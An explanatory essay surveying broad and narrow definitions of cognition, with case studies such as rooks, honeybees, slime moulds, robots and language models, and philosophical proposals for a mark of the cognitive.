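# What counts as cognition: broad and narrow definitions across organisms and machines

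## What would a definition of cognition have to do?

Cognition is the usual collective name for perceiving, remembering, learning, reasoning and deciding, the processes through which a person comes to know things and uses that knowledge. Psychologists, neuroscientists, philosophers, linguists and computer scientists all study it, often under the heading of cognitive science. They agree well enough about the central examples, for instance that recalling a telephone number is cognition and sneezing is not, but they disagree about how far the word extends beyond people to other animals, plants, microbes and machines.

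The computer scientist Gordana Dodig-Crnkovic has put the difficulty as a dilemma. Dodig-Crnkovic (2014), in *Modeling Life as Cognitive Info-Computation*, set two well-known definitions side by side. Ulric Neisser, whose 1967 textbook many psychologists regard as the founding book of their field, counted as cognition every process by which input from the senses is "transformed, reduced, elaborated, stored, recovered and used". That, she objected, is so broad that it includes present-day robots. The Oxford dictionary has a "mental action or process of acquiring knowledge and understanding" by way of thought, experience and the senses, and that, on her reading, applies only to humans. (The wording doesn't mention humans. Her reading depends on taking words like "mental" and "understanding" to pick out something that only people have.)

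A definition of cognition is broad here if it covers most or all organisms, and often some machines. It is narrow if it restricts cognition to humans, or to the few systems with capacities such as reasoning or the use of concepts. In these terms, Dodig-Crnkovic objects that the broad definition includes too much and the narrow one excludes nearly all living things. Whether either objection is a good one depends on what the definition is for.

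### The word and its neighbours

The history of the word "cognition" is of limited help in defining it. English speakers took the word in the fifteenth century from the Latin *cognoscere*, "to get to know", and it is related to "recognise", "agnostic" and "knowledge". *Mill and Mental Phenomena*, a study of John Stuart Mill's place in the science of cognition, cites a similar early gloss, "a getting to know, acquaintance, notion, knowledge".

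Gershenson's *On the Notion of Cognition* (2003) builds on the etymology of "cognition". If cognition is getting to know, then a system is cognitive if it knows something. People know how to build houses, and animals know how to survive. A robot may know how to perform its task, a thermostat may know when the room is too hot, and a tree may know when spring has come, because it blossoms. Gershenson extends the argument even to a rock, which "knows" how to fall if someone can find a context where saying so makes sense. He accepts this result because he holds that cognition is a description observers give of a system in some context, not an ingredient of the system. In his example, a bee is cognitive in the context of navigation but not in the context of chess. Many readers will take the rock as a reason to look for a mistake in the argument. Either way, the etymology doesn't settle what counts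 as cognition, because we still have to decide what counts as knowing.

A definition of cognition has to distinguish it from consciousness and intelligence. A system is conscious if it has any experience at all, and cognition may occur without it. The psychologist Richard Byrne, one of eleven contributors to Bayne, Brainard and colleagues (2019), *What is cognition?*, counts acquiring, storing, retrieving and processing information as cognition "regardless of whether these processes are explicit or conscious". A biologist can therefore attribute cognition to bacteria without attributing feelings to them. *Morphological Computation and Learning to Learn In Natural Intelligent Systems And AI* (2020) treats cognition as a property of all living organisms, but describes the basis for also attributing consciousness to them as unclear. Intelligence is an ability, which a system can have more or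 less of. Dodig-Crnkovic (2026), in *De-anthropomorphizing the mind*, defines it as the ability to learn, solve problems and adapt behaviour, and reserves "cognition" for the process of taking in and using information.

Many definitions of cognition use a third word, representation, which means an internal state that stands for something and can be used in its place. In Byrne's example, an animal whose brain registers cold only as an unpleasant sensation can learn to avoid the places where it has felt cold. An animal whose brain instead registers cold as a point on a scale from very cold to very hot can try to move along that scale, for example by exercising or huddling with others. The two animals might behave alike for a long time, even though they have different internal states to work with.

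In *Embodied cognitive evolution and the limits of convergence* (2025), Barton and Barrett write that comparative psychologists, who study the minds of different species, typically take cognition to mean that an animal generates representations that can stand in for absent things and manipulates them to solve a problem. But they point out that these researchers have little agreement on what would show that an animal has such representations. Scrub jays, for example, adjust their foraging in ways that fit an internal record of what happened, where and when. This behavior doesn't rule out other explanations, so cautious researchers write of "episodic-like" memory. A definition of cognition that requires representation is therefore at least as hard to apply as the tests for representation.

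### What people want definitions for

Definitions have different goals, and people judge them accordingly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Definitions* (2008) gives several examples. A commission defining a border may aim at precision, a supreme court defining "person" at fairness, a lexicographer at accuracy, and a mathematician defining "group" at fruitfulness. Nobody faults the mathematician's definition for differing from everyday usage. People have wanted a definition of cognition to do at least four different things, and a definition that works for one of them can be useless for another.

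The most modest kind of definition reports how a word is used. In *Definition*, Hitchcock treats such a report as a hypothesis about what speakers have meant by the word, to be judged by its accuracy. Dictionaries give definitions of this kind. *Early transitions in the evolution of cognition* (2025) also gives one. It reports that "cognition" traditionally means internal processes that are typically assumed to involve forming and manipulating representations, and often assumed to depend on a nervous system. That report seems right, but it can't settle whether slime moulds are cognitive. It can establish at most that people who used the word in the traditional way assumed they were not.

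A definition may also mark the boundaries of a science, which affects what students learn, whom departments hire, and whether a panel funding cognitive science should support research on plants. Cecilia Heyes, another contributor to the 2019 collection, thinks a very loose definition is enough for this purpose. To a first approximation, she writes, cognition is what cognitive scientists study, just as life is what life scientists study, and the word serves "merely to gesture towards a domain of investigation". In her view, precision comes from more specific terms, such as "learning" and "attention". Her comparison with biology is fair, since biologists work well without an agreed definition of life. But such a loose definition doesn't help a funding panel decide whether to support research on plants.

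Deciding disputed cases demands much more of a definition. Fábregas-Tejeda and Sims (2025), in *On the prospects of basal cognition research becoming fully evolutionary*, call this the definition-first approach. Researchers first choose a criterion that separates cognition from other biological processes, such as metabolism, and then use it to decide whether the disputed organism has cognition.

The word "unemployed" shows what defining a term involves. Hitchcock mentions the people who draft labour-force surveys, who must decide which people without paid work to call "unemployed". The word's extension is the set of people it applies to. Having no job is a necessary condition for being in that set, since nobody with a job belongs to it. It is not a sufficient condition, because a retired woman of eighty and a child of six have no jobs but are not unemployed. Suppose the drafters add that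 the person must want work, be free to start, and have looked for a job in the past four weeks. If they have chosen well, the conditions are now jointly sufficient, meaning that anyone who meets all of them is unemployed. The drafters stipulated the four-week limit, which is not part of the word's ordinary meaning. To stipulate is to lay down a meaning without claiming that earlier speakers used the word that way. A man who stopped looking five weeks ago falls outside the extension, and he may well object to the limit, but not on the grounds that the drafters got a fact wrong.

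Some philosophers want the same for cognition. They look for a "mark of the cognitive", a set of conditions that all cognitive processes meet and nothing else does, and they test their candidates with counterexamples. In the terms of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a definition is extensionally adequate if there are no actual counterexamples to it, and intensionally adequate if there are no possible ones either. (The stricter standard matters for cognition, since the possible cases include machines that nobody has built yet.)

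A counterexample persuades only people who already agree about the case. The retired woman shows that "has no job" fails as a definition of "unemployed" because everyone accepts that she is not unemployed. But if a critic offers a bacterium as a counterexample to a broad definition of cognition, the definition's defender can reply that bacteria are cognitive. The cases people wanted a definition to settle are the ones where they have no independent way to check its answer, so they end up settling them by stipulation. The philosopher Tim Bayne, who opens the 2019 collection, concedes that any definition of cognition arguably "must involve a certain amount of stipulation". This need not be a flaw. Rudolf Carnap used the term "explication" for a definition that respects the central uses of a word and stipulates about the rest, and an explication is judged by how well it serves its purpose. Anyone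 who uses one to decide whether bacteria are cognitive therefore needs to state that purpose.

Fábregas-Tejeda and Sims harshly criticize the record of the definition-first approach. They compare it to fighting the hydra, because each attempt to define cognition raises further questions, which call for further criteria. They have some motive to be severe, since they recommend a rival approach that starts from evolution. But the problem with counterexamples is an independent reason to expect such a record.

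The last job of a definition is to provide a basis for comparing systems. Hitchcock gives the example of medical researchers who discuss how to define a condition so that they can compare results from different groups. For this purpose, a somewhat arbitrary line does little harm as long as everyone draws it in the same place. Two countries can compare their unemployment rates if both use the four-week rule, but not if one of them switches to six months.

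### Seven cases and two requirements

Comparison is the job that matters most when organisms and machines are both in view, and it is easiest to think about with particular systems in hand. These seven cover most of the range over which people disagree:

- A bacterium, which swims along and, when the concentration of some chemical around it changes, may switch to tumbling. Some biologists describe the switch as a decision.
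- The slime mould *Physarum polycephalum*, a single large cell with many nuclei and no nervous system. Researchers have used slime moulds to find shortest paths, and *Thoughts from the forest floor* (2023) reviews the case for cognition in this one.
- A honeybee, which has a very small brain and learns and remembers complex foraging routes.
- A rook, a bird of the crow family. In one well-known experiment rooks dropped stones into a container of water until a floating worm came within reach.
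- A human adult, whom every definition includes.
- A floor-cleaning robot. The simplest kind turns when it bumps into something, and more expensive ones build a map of the room and plan a route over it.
- A language model, the sort of program behind ChatGPT, which developers train on very large amounts of text. It converses fluently and has no body to keep alive.

A basis for comparing these seven must apply to all of them and distinguish between them. Weight does both for a bicycle, a lorry and a ferry. The number of wheels fails the first requirement because a ferry has none, and "carries people" fails the second because it is true of all three. Dodig-Crnkovic sets much the same requirements in her 2026 paper, though only for living things. She writes that definitions should be broad enough to include organisms with and without nervous systems, and "precise enough to differentiate between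 levels of complexity".

Critics say narrow definitions fail the first requirement. If cognition requires reasoning with concepts, the bacterium, the slime mould and the simple robot are all excluded, and the definition doesn't show how the three differ. Critics say broad definitions fail the second, because if processing and using sensory input is enough, the bacterium, the bee and the human all count equally as cognitive.

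Both accusations have some merit, but part of the problem is that the definitions share a yes-or-no form. A single yes-or-no condition can sort seven systems into at most two groups, and a condition that all seven meet puts them in one. A basis for comparison can satisfy both requirements only if it comes in degrees or consists of several features that a system can have separately.

In a 2026 proposal, Dodig-Crnkovic defines cognition as the way an organism takes in, processes and stores information and uses it to guide its behaviour and its interactions with its surroundings. Every living thing is cognitive by that definition, so the definition alone can't distinguish a bacterium from an ape. She distinguishes them in a separate table, which ranges from chemical signalling in bacteria, through the neural cognition of insects, to abstract thought and long-term planning in great apes and humans.

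The first requirement is harder for her to meet once the comparison includes machines. In 2014 she wanted a single framework for living organisms and artificial cognitive agents, but in 2026 she restricts "cognition proper" to living systems. Apart from the word "organism", the new definition is fairly close to Neisser's, and a floor-cleaning robot that maps a room seems to meet the rest of it. Because of that one word, the definition can be used to compare a bacterium with a bee, but not a bee with the robot or the language model.

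## Why has no definition been agreed?

In 2019 Geoffrey North, the editor of the journal *Current Biology*, asked eleven researchers what they understood by "cognition". He had in mind arguments about whether rooks that raise a water level with stones "know" about displacement, whether it makes sense to speak of cognition in plants, whether the word covers only abstract operations that come between sensing and moving, and which impairments in schizophrenia are cognitive.

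The eleven came from several fields. Tim Bayne is a philosopher, David Brainard studies human vision, and Bence Ölveczky and Michael Shadlen are neuroscientists. Richard Byrne, Cecilia Heyes and Thomas Suddendorf are psychologists interested in animals. Nicky Clayton works on crows and jays, Jennifer Mather on octopuses and Lars Chittka on bees, and Barbara Webb builds robots modelled on insects.

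### Eleven answers and some larger surveys

The answers in Bayne and colleagues fall roughly into three groups. Byrne, Heyes, Mather and Suddendorf count almost any process of taking in, storing and using information as cognition. Mather and Suddendorf both quote Neisser's 1967 definition. Bayne, Chittka, Shadlen and Webb require something more, such as concepts or an internal model of the world. Their wording differs a good deal, but each requires some independence from what the animal's senses are registering at that moment. The remaining three don't offer a definition. Brainard explains how researchers on perception try to keep cognition out of their measurements, Clayton describes the questions that researchers in two fields ask about it, and Ölveczky would rather drop the word.

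This sorting leaves out some differences. Byrne thinks of cognition as an approach to studying behaviour, so he thinks it is a mistake to ask which animals "are cognitive". Mather assumes that the processes on Neisser's list happen in a brain, which Neisser's wording doesn't require.

Researchers can differ over whether a behaviour counts as cognition without disputing what the animal does. For example, an animal may avoid an odour because a shock once followed it. Webb excludes such simple learned associations from cognition. Suddendorf points out that Neisser's definition includes learning by association, and Chittka sees no clear line between such learning and cognition.

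Later readers disagree about what the eleven contributors said. Barton and Barrett write that most of them explicitly mentioned the importance of mental representation, while *Unification of Mind and Matter through Hierarchical Extension of Cognition* (2024) names "information" as the key term. The answers don't support either reading very well. Only Bayne and Byrne plainly include representation in their own accounts, though Webb may too if using a model counts. Bayne, Shadlen and Webb define cognition without mentioning information.

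Ölveczky had spent the previous month asking colleagues who liked the word "cognition" to define it. He lists five replies: cognition requires learning, isn't a reflex, depends on activity that the brain generates internally, needs access to stored models and relationships, or relies on spatial maps. He doesn't say how many people he asked, so this evidence is anecdotal. The definitions overlap, since a rat that takes a detour home using a learned map meets all five. They disagree on other cases, such as recalling a telephone number, which requires learning but no spatial map.

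His remedy is to do away with "cognition". He argues that neural circuits carry out algorithms and that neuroscientists need a new vocabulary to describe them precisely, though he admits this won't be easy. Favela and Machery (2024), in *Precis of “Investigating the Concept of Representation in the Neural and Psychological Sciences”*, consider the same remedy for "representation". They doubt it would work, because the word is already widely used and the whole field would have to accept a replacement. They are equally doubtful about reforming the concept, since scientists show little interest in clarifying it. Much the same probably holds for "cognition", which appears in the names of journals and departments.

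The eleven invited contributors are not a representative sample, and none specialises in plants or microbes, so the real range of opinion is probably wider. Bueno-Guerra (2021), in *Where Is Ethology Heading?*, surveyed 98 animal behaviour researchers. Seventy (71.4%) said that researchers in their field agree only on a limited core of concepts. In a second round, 35 people rated the consensus on eleven concepts from 1 (little) to 3 (a lot). "Cognition" averaged 1.94, compared with 2.63 for associative learning (learning that one thing goes with another) and 2.80 for evolutionary theory. Culture, language and emotion scored lower than cognition.

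Bueno-Guerra recruited respondents through colleagues, associations and Twitter, and warns that the sample is unlikely to be representative. The ratings also measure how much agreement respondents think there is, and they could be wrong. Still, the gap between the ratings for "cognition" and "associative learning" suggests that researchers can agree fairly well about a particular process without agreeing on whether to call it cognitive.

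Farrar, Ostojić and Clayton (2021), in *The hidden side of animal cognition research*, had a larger sample, 210 of the 969 researchers they reached, but they asked about bias, statistics and replication, not about the meaning of "cognition". More than 70% endorsed Morgan's canon, the rule that nobody should explain behaviour by a "higher" psychological process if a "lower" one will do. Researchers need a ranking of processes to apply that rule, and Farrar and colleagues didn't ask whether they share one. There still seems to be no large survey of what researchers mean by "cognition". Charlène Gémard, writing for a group based in France, Belgium and Britain, has invited colleagues in fields from toxicology to psychology to take part in one.

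### The rooks and the stones

Heyes attributes much of the disagreement to a split between cognition conservatives and cognition liberals. When conservatives call a process cognitive, they mean that it has something fundamental in common with human thought. In practice, this means reasoning that works on sentence-like representations, involves beliefs and desires, and is usually conscious. Liberals, who include Heyes, mean that a process handles information adaptively and that scientists can usefully model it as computation.

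She thinks both usages are legitimate but criticises both. Conservatives have to say that much of what cognitive scientists publish, such as work on plants, shoals of fish or swarms of bees, has nothing to do with cognition. Liberals rely on words like "information" and "computation", which most of them never define.

Her test case is an experiment that Christopher Bird and Nathan Emery published in 2009, in which they gave captive rooks some stones and a tube of water with a worm floating out of reach. Science News' *Tool use to crow about* reports that the birds quickly learned, on their own, to bring the worm within reach by dropping the stones in. According to a University of Cambridge account, the rooks dropped the exact number of stones needed, and waited until the water was high enough instead of reaching for the worm after every stone. When the stones differed in size, the birds came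 to prefer the larger ones, though not straight away. In a third experiment, they recognised that sawdust didn't behave like water.

On the liberal definition, a rook that drops stones into water to raise it and reach food is plainly showing cognition, because it perceives the height of the water and uses it to guide what it does next. On the conservative definition, the answer depends on whether the rook reasoned, and Heyes insists that anyone who thinks it did should state exactly what the bird knows. For example, the rook might believe that sunken objects push water upwards, infer that a bigger stone will push it further, and pick a big stone for that reason.

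The rival explanation is reinforcement learning, in which an animal repeats whatever has brought it closer to a reward. Each stone visibly lifts the worm, and big stones lift it faster, so the animal could learn to prefer them without understanding displacement. The slow start with the big stones supports this explanation, since one would expect a rook that understood displacement to choose them at once. The waiting could mean that the birds worked out in advance how many stones they needed, or just that they had learned how far their beaks reach.

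Heyes thinks the rooks are no more likely to be reasoning than rats that press levers for food pellets. Hennefield, Hwang and colleagues (2018) support her in *Meta-analytic techniques reveal that corvid causal reasoning…*, which pooled some 32 experiments on rooks, crows and jays from five articles and attributed the birds' success to trial and error. Clayton disagrees and thinks a combination of cognitive and associative processes best explains what the birds do.

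If Hennefield and colleagues are right, the rooks were learning by trial and error, not reasoning, so their behaviour isn't cognitive under a conservative definition. It still is under a liberal one, because trial-and-error learning also handles information adaptively. More experiments with rooks can't settle which definition to adopt, because they can only show which process the birds use.

Heyes goes further and suggests that the rook paper got into a prestigious journal because people confused the two senses. She gives no evidence about what the editors were thinking, and there are other explanations. For example, they may have liked the story of a bird acting out one of Aesop's fables. But Chittka makes a similar complaint about claims of cognition in plants and ant colonies. He says they rely on an all-inclusive definition while implying that some sort of thinking is going on.

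### Is the word just ambiguous?

Bayne doubts that "cognition" has a single stable meaning, and thinks that no one definition is likely to cover all its legitimate uses. He points out that the same is true of "gene" and "species".

In *Rethinking the Problem of Cognition*, Akagi (2017) distinguishes two senses of "cognition". The older sense is something like rational thought, as opposed to perception and emotion. In the 1920s, he says, it would have been bizarre to call a sensation cognitive. Late in the twentieth century, scientists also began to use the word for everything cognitive science studies, including perception and emotion. Scientists now use both senses, sometimes in the same department.

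The ambiguity of "cognition" explains only part of the disagreement. People who argue about plants mostly use the inclusive sense. In Akagi's example, Francisco Calvo Garzón holds that plants have cognitive processes because they represent their environment, and William Ramsey denies it because he thinks nothing plants do is worth calling representation. Labelling the senses of "cognition" wouldn't settle their dispute, because they disagree about what counts as a representation.

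Akagi also notes that researchers in rival camps often use the same modelling techniques and the same kinds of experiment and subject. That would be odd if they were studying unrelated things that share a name, like river banks and banks that lend money.

Definitions of cognition differ in more than how strict they are. One researcher may accept that a tool can be part of a person's cognition but deny that plants have any, and another may hold the reverse. Their views can't both be placed on a single scale from conservative to liberal.

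Bayne's comparison with "gene" also doesn't explain why people who study cognition have been much more bothered by their undefined terms than biologists, few of whom seem upset about theirs.

### The search for a mark of the cognitive

Fred Adams and Rebecca Garrison called it "embarrassing to say the least" that a science of cognition has no account of what constitutes cognition. Jesse Prinz called the lack of a definition "scandalous". Akagi, who quotes both complaints, calls this the problem of cognition: there is no satisfying account of what cognition is, and many people feel there should be one.

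He thinks people feel strongly about the definition because they expect it to settle what scientists should study. Biologists study viruses even though many definitions of life exclude them. But when someone concludes that using a tool is not a cognitive process, they usually imply that cognitive scientists shouldn't try to model it.

The search for a mark of the cognitive grew out of a dispute over whether cognitive processes can extend outside the brain and body. In 1998 Andy Clark and David Chalmers argued that they can. Their best-known example is a man with a failing memory who looks up an address in his notebook. They counted the notebook as part of his mind because it does for him what memory does for other people. In 2001 Fred Adams and Ken Aizawa replied with a proposed mark of the cognitive, which they used to argue that much research on extended cognition was misguided. Mark Rowlands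 later proposed a different mark and concluded that the research was legitimate.

Akagi lists four things a definition might do: settle which research programmes are legitimate, make explicit what cognitive scientists have learned about their subject, explain the field to outsiders, and give philosophers working on other questions something they can rely on. These aims conflict, because a definition that settles disputes has to take sides, while one that describes the field to students or philosophers has to show what is still in dispute. For example, a student who learned from Adams and Aizawa that notebooks are never part of cognition would have learned only one side's opinion.

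Akagi would therefore stop trying to settle the disputed cases. He wants an "ecumenical" account, which he pictures as two concentric circles. The inner circle holds the processes that cognitive scientists agree are cognitive, such as those involved in vision. The ring around it holds the controversial ones, including those of plants, robots and people with notebooks. Anything that nobody counts as cognition lies outside both. As well as recording these opinions, a good account would explain why people disagree about the cases in the ring.

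A reviewer objected that this solves nothing. Akagi replies that the lack of any positive account of cognition is a separate problem from the disputed cases, so progress on it is worthwhile even if the disputes remain unresolved. That seems fair, although the disputes were largely why people were so anxious for a definition, and a funding panel would still have to decide whether plants count as cognitive.

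### Rival traditions

*Why can't we say what cognition is* (Facchin 2023) offers an explanation for why the disagreement persists, starting from the history of the field. Early artificial intelligence researchers tried to make computers play draughts, and took such feats to be central cases of thought. Many cognitive scientists now start from skilled movement guided by the senses. Only humans and some computers play draughts, but if skilled movement is the central case, all multicellular animals qualify, and arguably so do plants, single cells and simple robots.

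Facchin argues that nobody can currently supply a mark of the cognitive. He says people want such a mark to pick out all and only the cognitive systems, guide scientists' choice of research traditions, and determine which disciplines belong to cognitive science. To do all that, he argues, it would have to capture a scientific kind, a grouping that supports the general principles of a science.

Philosophers who propose conditions for cognition often defend them by appeal to intuition, for instance by saying that they can't see how cognition could occur without representations. But intuition has often been a poor guide to scientific kinds. For example, people classed two different minerals, jadeite and nephrite, together as jade. Facchin therefore distinguishes trying to capture an everyday concept of cognition from trying to capture a scientific kind, and argues against both.

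He doubts that there is a single everyday concept to capture. He cites one study in which Italian high-school students were more willing than Japanese students to credit androids with mental abilities, and another in which 44% of Swiss people thought robots were genuinely intelligent and 56% did not. This evidence is thin, because the Swiss study dates from 2005 and asked about intelligence, and because people who share a concept can still disagree about whether it applies to robots.

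Facchin's appeal to the psychology of concepts is stronger. According to the leading theories, people classify things by their overall resemblance to typical or remembered examples, so everyday concepts have no strictly necessary conditions. Even if philosophers found some, they wouldn't serve the purposes Facchin lists. Everyday categories have not worked well in the science of the mind. Psychologists have had to divide "memory", for example, into several kinds.

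Cognitive scientists belong to competing traditions, each with its own implicit answer to what cognition is, so their field doesn't identify a single scientific kind. The founders in the 1950s treated cognition as the manipulation of symbols, as in a digital computer. Connectionists model it with networks of simple units, loosely based on the cortex. Others see it as the activity of a self-organising system, which may include the body and its surroundings, or as a kind of prediction. Some of these answers contradict each other. One tradition holds that cognition is essentially independent of the environment, while several others hold that it essentially depends on it. A definition that joined all the answers with "or" would avoid the contradiction, but it would give scientists no reason to change what they already do.

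Researchers have to choose a definition, and Facchin thinks that neither evidence nor argument will force them to choose a particular one. For example, both sides of the dispute over representations accept that internal states help to explain behaviour and that some of these states track things in the world. They disagree about whether to call those states representations, and looking inside a brain doesn't show who is right.

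Arguments have rarely finished off a tradition either. Noam Chomsky's attack on behaviourism persuaded a great many people, and there are still behaviourists. Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert published a rigorous critique of early neural networks in 1969, and other researchers went on building them. (Today's language models are neural networks, so it's as well that they did.)

Choosing a tradition might not settle the definition. Active inference, for example, is a tradition that treats cognition as a form of prediction. Within it, Corcoran and colleagues reserve cognition for organisms that can infer what would happen under different circumstances, while Kiverstein and Sims extend it to all or almost all living things.

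Facchin suspects that what researchers study influences how they define cognition. Microbiologists and botanists tend to favour definitions that their organisms can meet. Roboticists know that very simple machines can move about skilfully, so they favour definitions demanding enough to make it informative to say that a robot has cognition. The answers from 2019 fit this fairly well, though there are only eleven. Chittka, who works on bees, uses a definition that insects can meet and plants don't. Webb, who is known for robots that track sounds as crickets do, doesn't count that behaviour as cognition.

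One response is to wait and see which tradition wins, or whether some of them merge. Facchin considers both outcomes possible but unlikely. He also argues that anyone content to wait must think cognitive scientists will settle their traditions and boundaries without a mark of the cognitive, and so has little reason to look for one now. This is a good answer to the philosophers he has in mind, but it doesn't apply to someone who wants a definition for a different purpose, such as comparing a bee with a robot.

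Another response is that Facchin asks too much, because few scientific concepts have necessary and sufficient conditions. Cameron Buckner has proposed that cognition is a cluster of properties that tend to occur together because of an underlying mechanism, so a system could lack some of them and still count as cognitive. Other philosophers describe scientific concepts as patchworks, in which specialists use one word in different but connected ways. Facchin replies that the people searching for the mark of cognition set the standard themselves. A cluster leaves uncertain cases, and a patchwork only describes how scientists talk, so neither would clearly settle which research to pursue. He does not object to such accounts if nobody mistakes them for a mark.

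Facchin dismisses cluster definitions too quickly. Earlier in the same paper, he accepts that a definition can do its jobs to a greater or lesser degree, and by that standard a cluster might do them reasonably well. Even with a grey area around plants, research on memory would still fall clearly inside cognitive science and research on digestion clearly outside it. But a cluster wouldn't settle whether plants have cognition, which is the kind of question people wanted a mark of the cognitive to answer.

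## What do narrow definitions require, and what do they leave out?

Some narrow definitions restrict cognition to humans, while others require a demanding ability, such as reasoning, and leave researchers to find out which systems have it. The two kinds may cover the same creatures today, but new evidence about other animals could change only what the second kind covers. If someone proved that rooks reason about displacement, rooks would count as cognitive under a definition that requires reasoning, but not under one that covers only humans.

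### Humans only

René Descartes is the usual example of someone who limited cognition to humans. As Ölveczky summarises him in Bayne and colleagues, Descartes held that humans have thoughts and feelings and that animals are mere machines. He named abilities that set people apart, above all the use of language, but he treated language as evidence of a rational soul. He believed that only humans had such a soul and that the soul did the thinking. Ölveczky credits Darwin with undermining this view by arguing that human and animal minds differ in degree and not in kind.

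Few definitions of cognition now mention humans explicitly, so a claim that a definition covers only humans needs checking. Dodig-Crnkovic made that claim about the Oxford dictionary's definition, but the quoted wording, acquiring "knowledge and understanding through thought, experience, and the senses", does not mention humans.

The last part of that wording fits many animals. A bee has senses, and a bee that returns to a good patch of clover has learned from experience. It is harder to say whether it has thoughts, but the dictionary probably lists thought, experience and the senses as different routes to knowledge, any one of which is enough. Otherwise, a woman who sees rain through a window wouldn't be cognising until she had also thought about it.

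So the result depends on what "knowledge" and "understanding" mean. If the bee knows where the clover is, it meets at least half of the definition. If knowledge requires a belief that the knower can give reasons for, the bee doesn't qualify, but neither does a human baby, and the definition covers only some humans. In the same paper, Dodig-Crnkovic reports arguments that plants have rudimentary forms of knowledge. If those forms count, the dictionary's definition excludes plants mainly through the adjective "mental", which it applies to the whole process.

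Her claim is therefore too strong. The dictionary's wording is vague enough that a reader can interpret it narrowly or fairly broadly. Her reading may partly reflect history, since she writes that until recently only humans were commonly accepted as cognitive agents.

### Thinking with concepts

Definitions that require an ability are more interesting because their authors say what the ability is. Bayne's is probably the strictest of the main proposals. He counts thinking, perceiving, remembering and so on as cognitive to the extent that they involve concepts, which he thinks have two crucial features.

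One narrow definition requires cognitive states to involve concepts, which must have two features. The first is that a thinker can recombine them. Bayne imagines someone called Juliette who has the concepts EAT, ME, WANT and LION. If she can think that the lion wants to eat her, she must also be able to think that she wants to eat the lion. If she can't, she doesn't really have those concepts, and her state of mind isn't cognitive. The second is independence from the stimulus. Juliette must be able to represent lions when none are present, because a state that occurs only when she is faced with a lion is more like an alarm.

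A human adult passes this test easily, but there is no good reason to think that a bacterium or a slime mould does. Whether a honeybee passes is disputed, and the disputed case is very like that of Juliette and the lion. A forager that has found nectar performs a dance in the hive that indicates the direction and distance of the food. *Conceptual recombination and stimulus-independence in non-human animals* (Danón, 2022) reports that the philosopher Peter Carruthers thinks bees can represent nectar as 200 metres north of the hive, and can also represent the hive as 200 metres north of the nectar.

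Aguilera Dreyse (2011), in *Do honeybees have concepts?*, argues that honeybees lack concepts, partly because they fail the philosopher Gareth Evans's generality constraint. The strict form of this constraint requires a thinker to be able to combine its concepts in every admissible way. Carruthers (2012) distinguishes several versions of the constraint and argues that the well-motivated ones support the claim that invertebrates have concepts.

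Danón suggests that the ability to recombine concepts comes in degrees. Building on work by the philosopher Elisabeth Camp, she distinguishes four grades. At the lowest, an animal can combine its concepts only to represent what is in front of it. Her examples are stilts and avocets, wading birds that react differently to predators of eggs and predators of chicks, but apparently only when they see one.

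Honeybees belong to the next grade. They can represent food that is out of sight, but as far as anyone knows they need a prompt, such as another bee's dance. At the third grade, an animal needs no prompt but can represent only the sorts of situation it has met before or represents innately. Danón's evidence includes an experiment in which great apes watched someone hide frozen juice, which they preferred, and a grape. After five minutes they went for the juice. After an hour, when the juice would have melted, they went for the grape. Danón thinks scrub jays, relatives of rooks, reach this grade too. The fourth grade requires new combinations that do not depend on experience, such as jokes and absurd stories. Humans can do this, and a few other animals may do so to a limited extent.

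Bayne doesn't say how much independence he wants. The bee represents absent food, so it seems to meet his condition as worded, but it doesn't choose when to represent it. Quilty-Dunn would drop the condition because he thinks that a concept is just a certain sort of representation and that having one requires no particular mental ability.

### Meaning that nobody assigned

*The bounds of cognition* (Adams and Aizawa, 2001) requires cognitive processes to involve "non-derived content". Content is what a word or a mental state is about. A printed word has derived content, because it gets its meaning from a convention among people. A brain state that is part of the thought that the cat is on the mat has non-derived content, because no convention makes it part of that thought. This condition is hard to rank beside Bayne's, because it concerns where a state gets its meaning, not what a thinker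 can do with it.

Adams and Aizawa's main argument is that derived content has to be derived from something. Suppose Mike's thoughts have content only because Ike interprets him as having them. Ike's interpretation must get its content from somewhere. If it comes from a third person who interprets Ike, the same question arises about that person. There must eventually be content that nobody assigned, and Adams and Aizawa see no reason why Mike's thoughts can't have it.

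They excluded the forgetful man's notebook because the address in it has only derived content and so isn't one of his memories. A floor-cleaning robot's map probably has only derived content too, if the robot's engineers decided what the symbols in it stand for.

Adams and Aizawa's condition is harder to apply to a bacterium, because they list several theories of how non-derived content arises without committing themselves to one. On the philosopher Fred Dretske's theory, a state means that something is present if its function within the system is to indicate that thing's presence. Some of a bacterium's molecules seem to have the function of indicating food, and nobody assigned them that function, so the condition might well admit bacteria even though it excludes notebooks. Menary (2010) complains that Adams and Aizawa have neither criteria for cognitive representation nor a naturalistic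 theory of what determines content, and calls this "a glaring hole".

Adams and Aizawa also require the process to be of the right kind. A computer program that held a conversation by looking up each reply in a stored list of all possible sensible conversations might behave just like a person. They don't count such a program as cognitive, because looking things up in a table is nothing like what goes on in a human speaker. They say the same of the chess programs of their day, which examined millions or billions of moves where a grandmaster considers very few.

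They admit that science can't yet say much about what the right kind of process is. In the meantime, the comparison is always with people. That is a weakness for studying other species, since a honeybee might find its way home very well by a method that human brains don't use.

Adams tightened the requirements in a 2018 paper on plants and bacteria. In *A Continuum of Intentionality*, Sims describes him as requiring conceptual content and repeats Adams's example of a warming room. Anyone who senses the rise in temperature also senses the rise in the average energy of the air molecules, because they are the same thing. But the same person can think that the room is getting warmer without thinking anything about molecules, because thoughts, unlike sensations, present things in one way and not another.

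Thoughts can also be false. Colaço (2022), in *Why studying plant cognition is valuable, even if plants aren't cognitive*, uses sunlight to illustrate this point. A person can mistakenly believe she is in the sun, but a plant whose sensors are working can't be wrong about it.

These stricter requirements exclude bacteria and plants, and presumably slime moulds. Adams compared a plant that folds its leaves in the cold to a garage door that stops when its sensor detects something in the way. He wrote that the plant "thinks not, cognizes not" (quoted in Segundo-Ortin and Calvo, *Are plants cognitive?*).

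The stricter requirements also exclude some of what people do. Sims describes how a baseball outfielder can catch a high ball by running so that it keeps a steady position in his field of view, without needing a concept of its trajectory or calculating where it will land. Cognitive scientists study this skill and many others that don't obviously involve concepts. Adams supports his criterion by appealing to what cognitive scientists mean by "cognition", but many of them evidently mean something wider. He could reply that catching a ball isn't cognition, whoever studies it, but that would be harder to defend given his appeal to their usage.

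### Working offline and using a model

Chittka's requirement is less demanding. He thinks knowing and thinking imply some "offline processing", meaning processing beyond neural activity that merely tracks what the senses are picking up. For example, an animal may combine information it acquired on separate occasions, or solve a problem by insight.

He is confident that some insects do this. In one experiment, bumblebees that had watched another bee solve a problem by moving an object improved on its method. In another, bumblebees learned how a scent was arranged on a flower and then recognised the same arrangement by sight.
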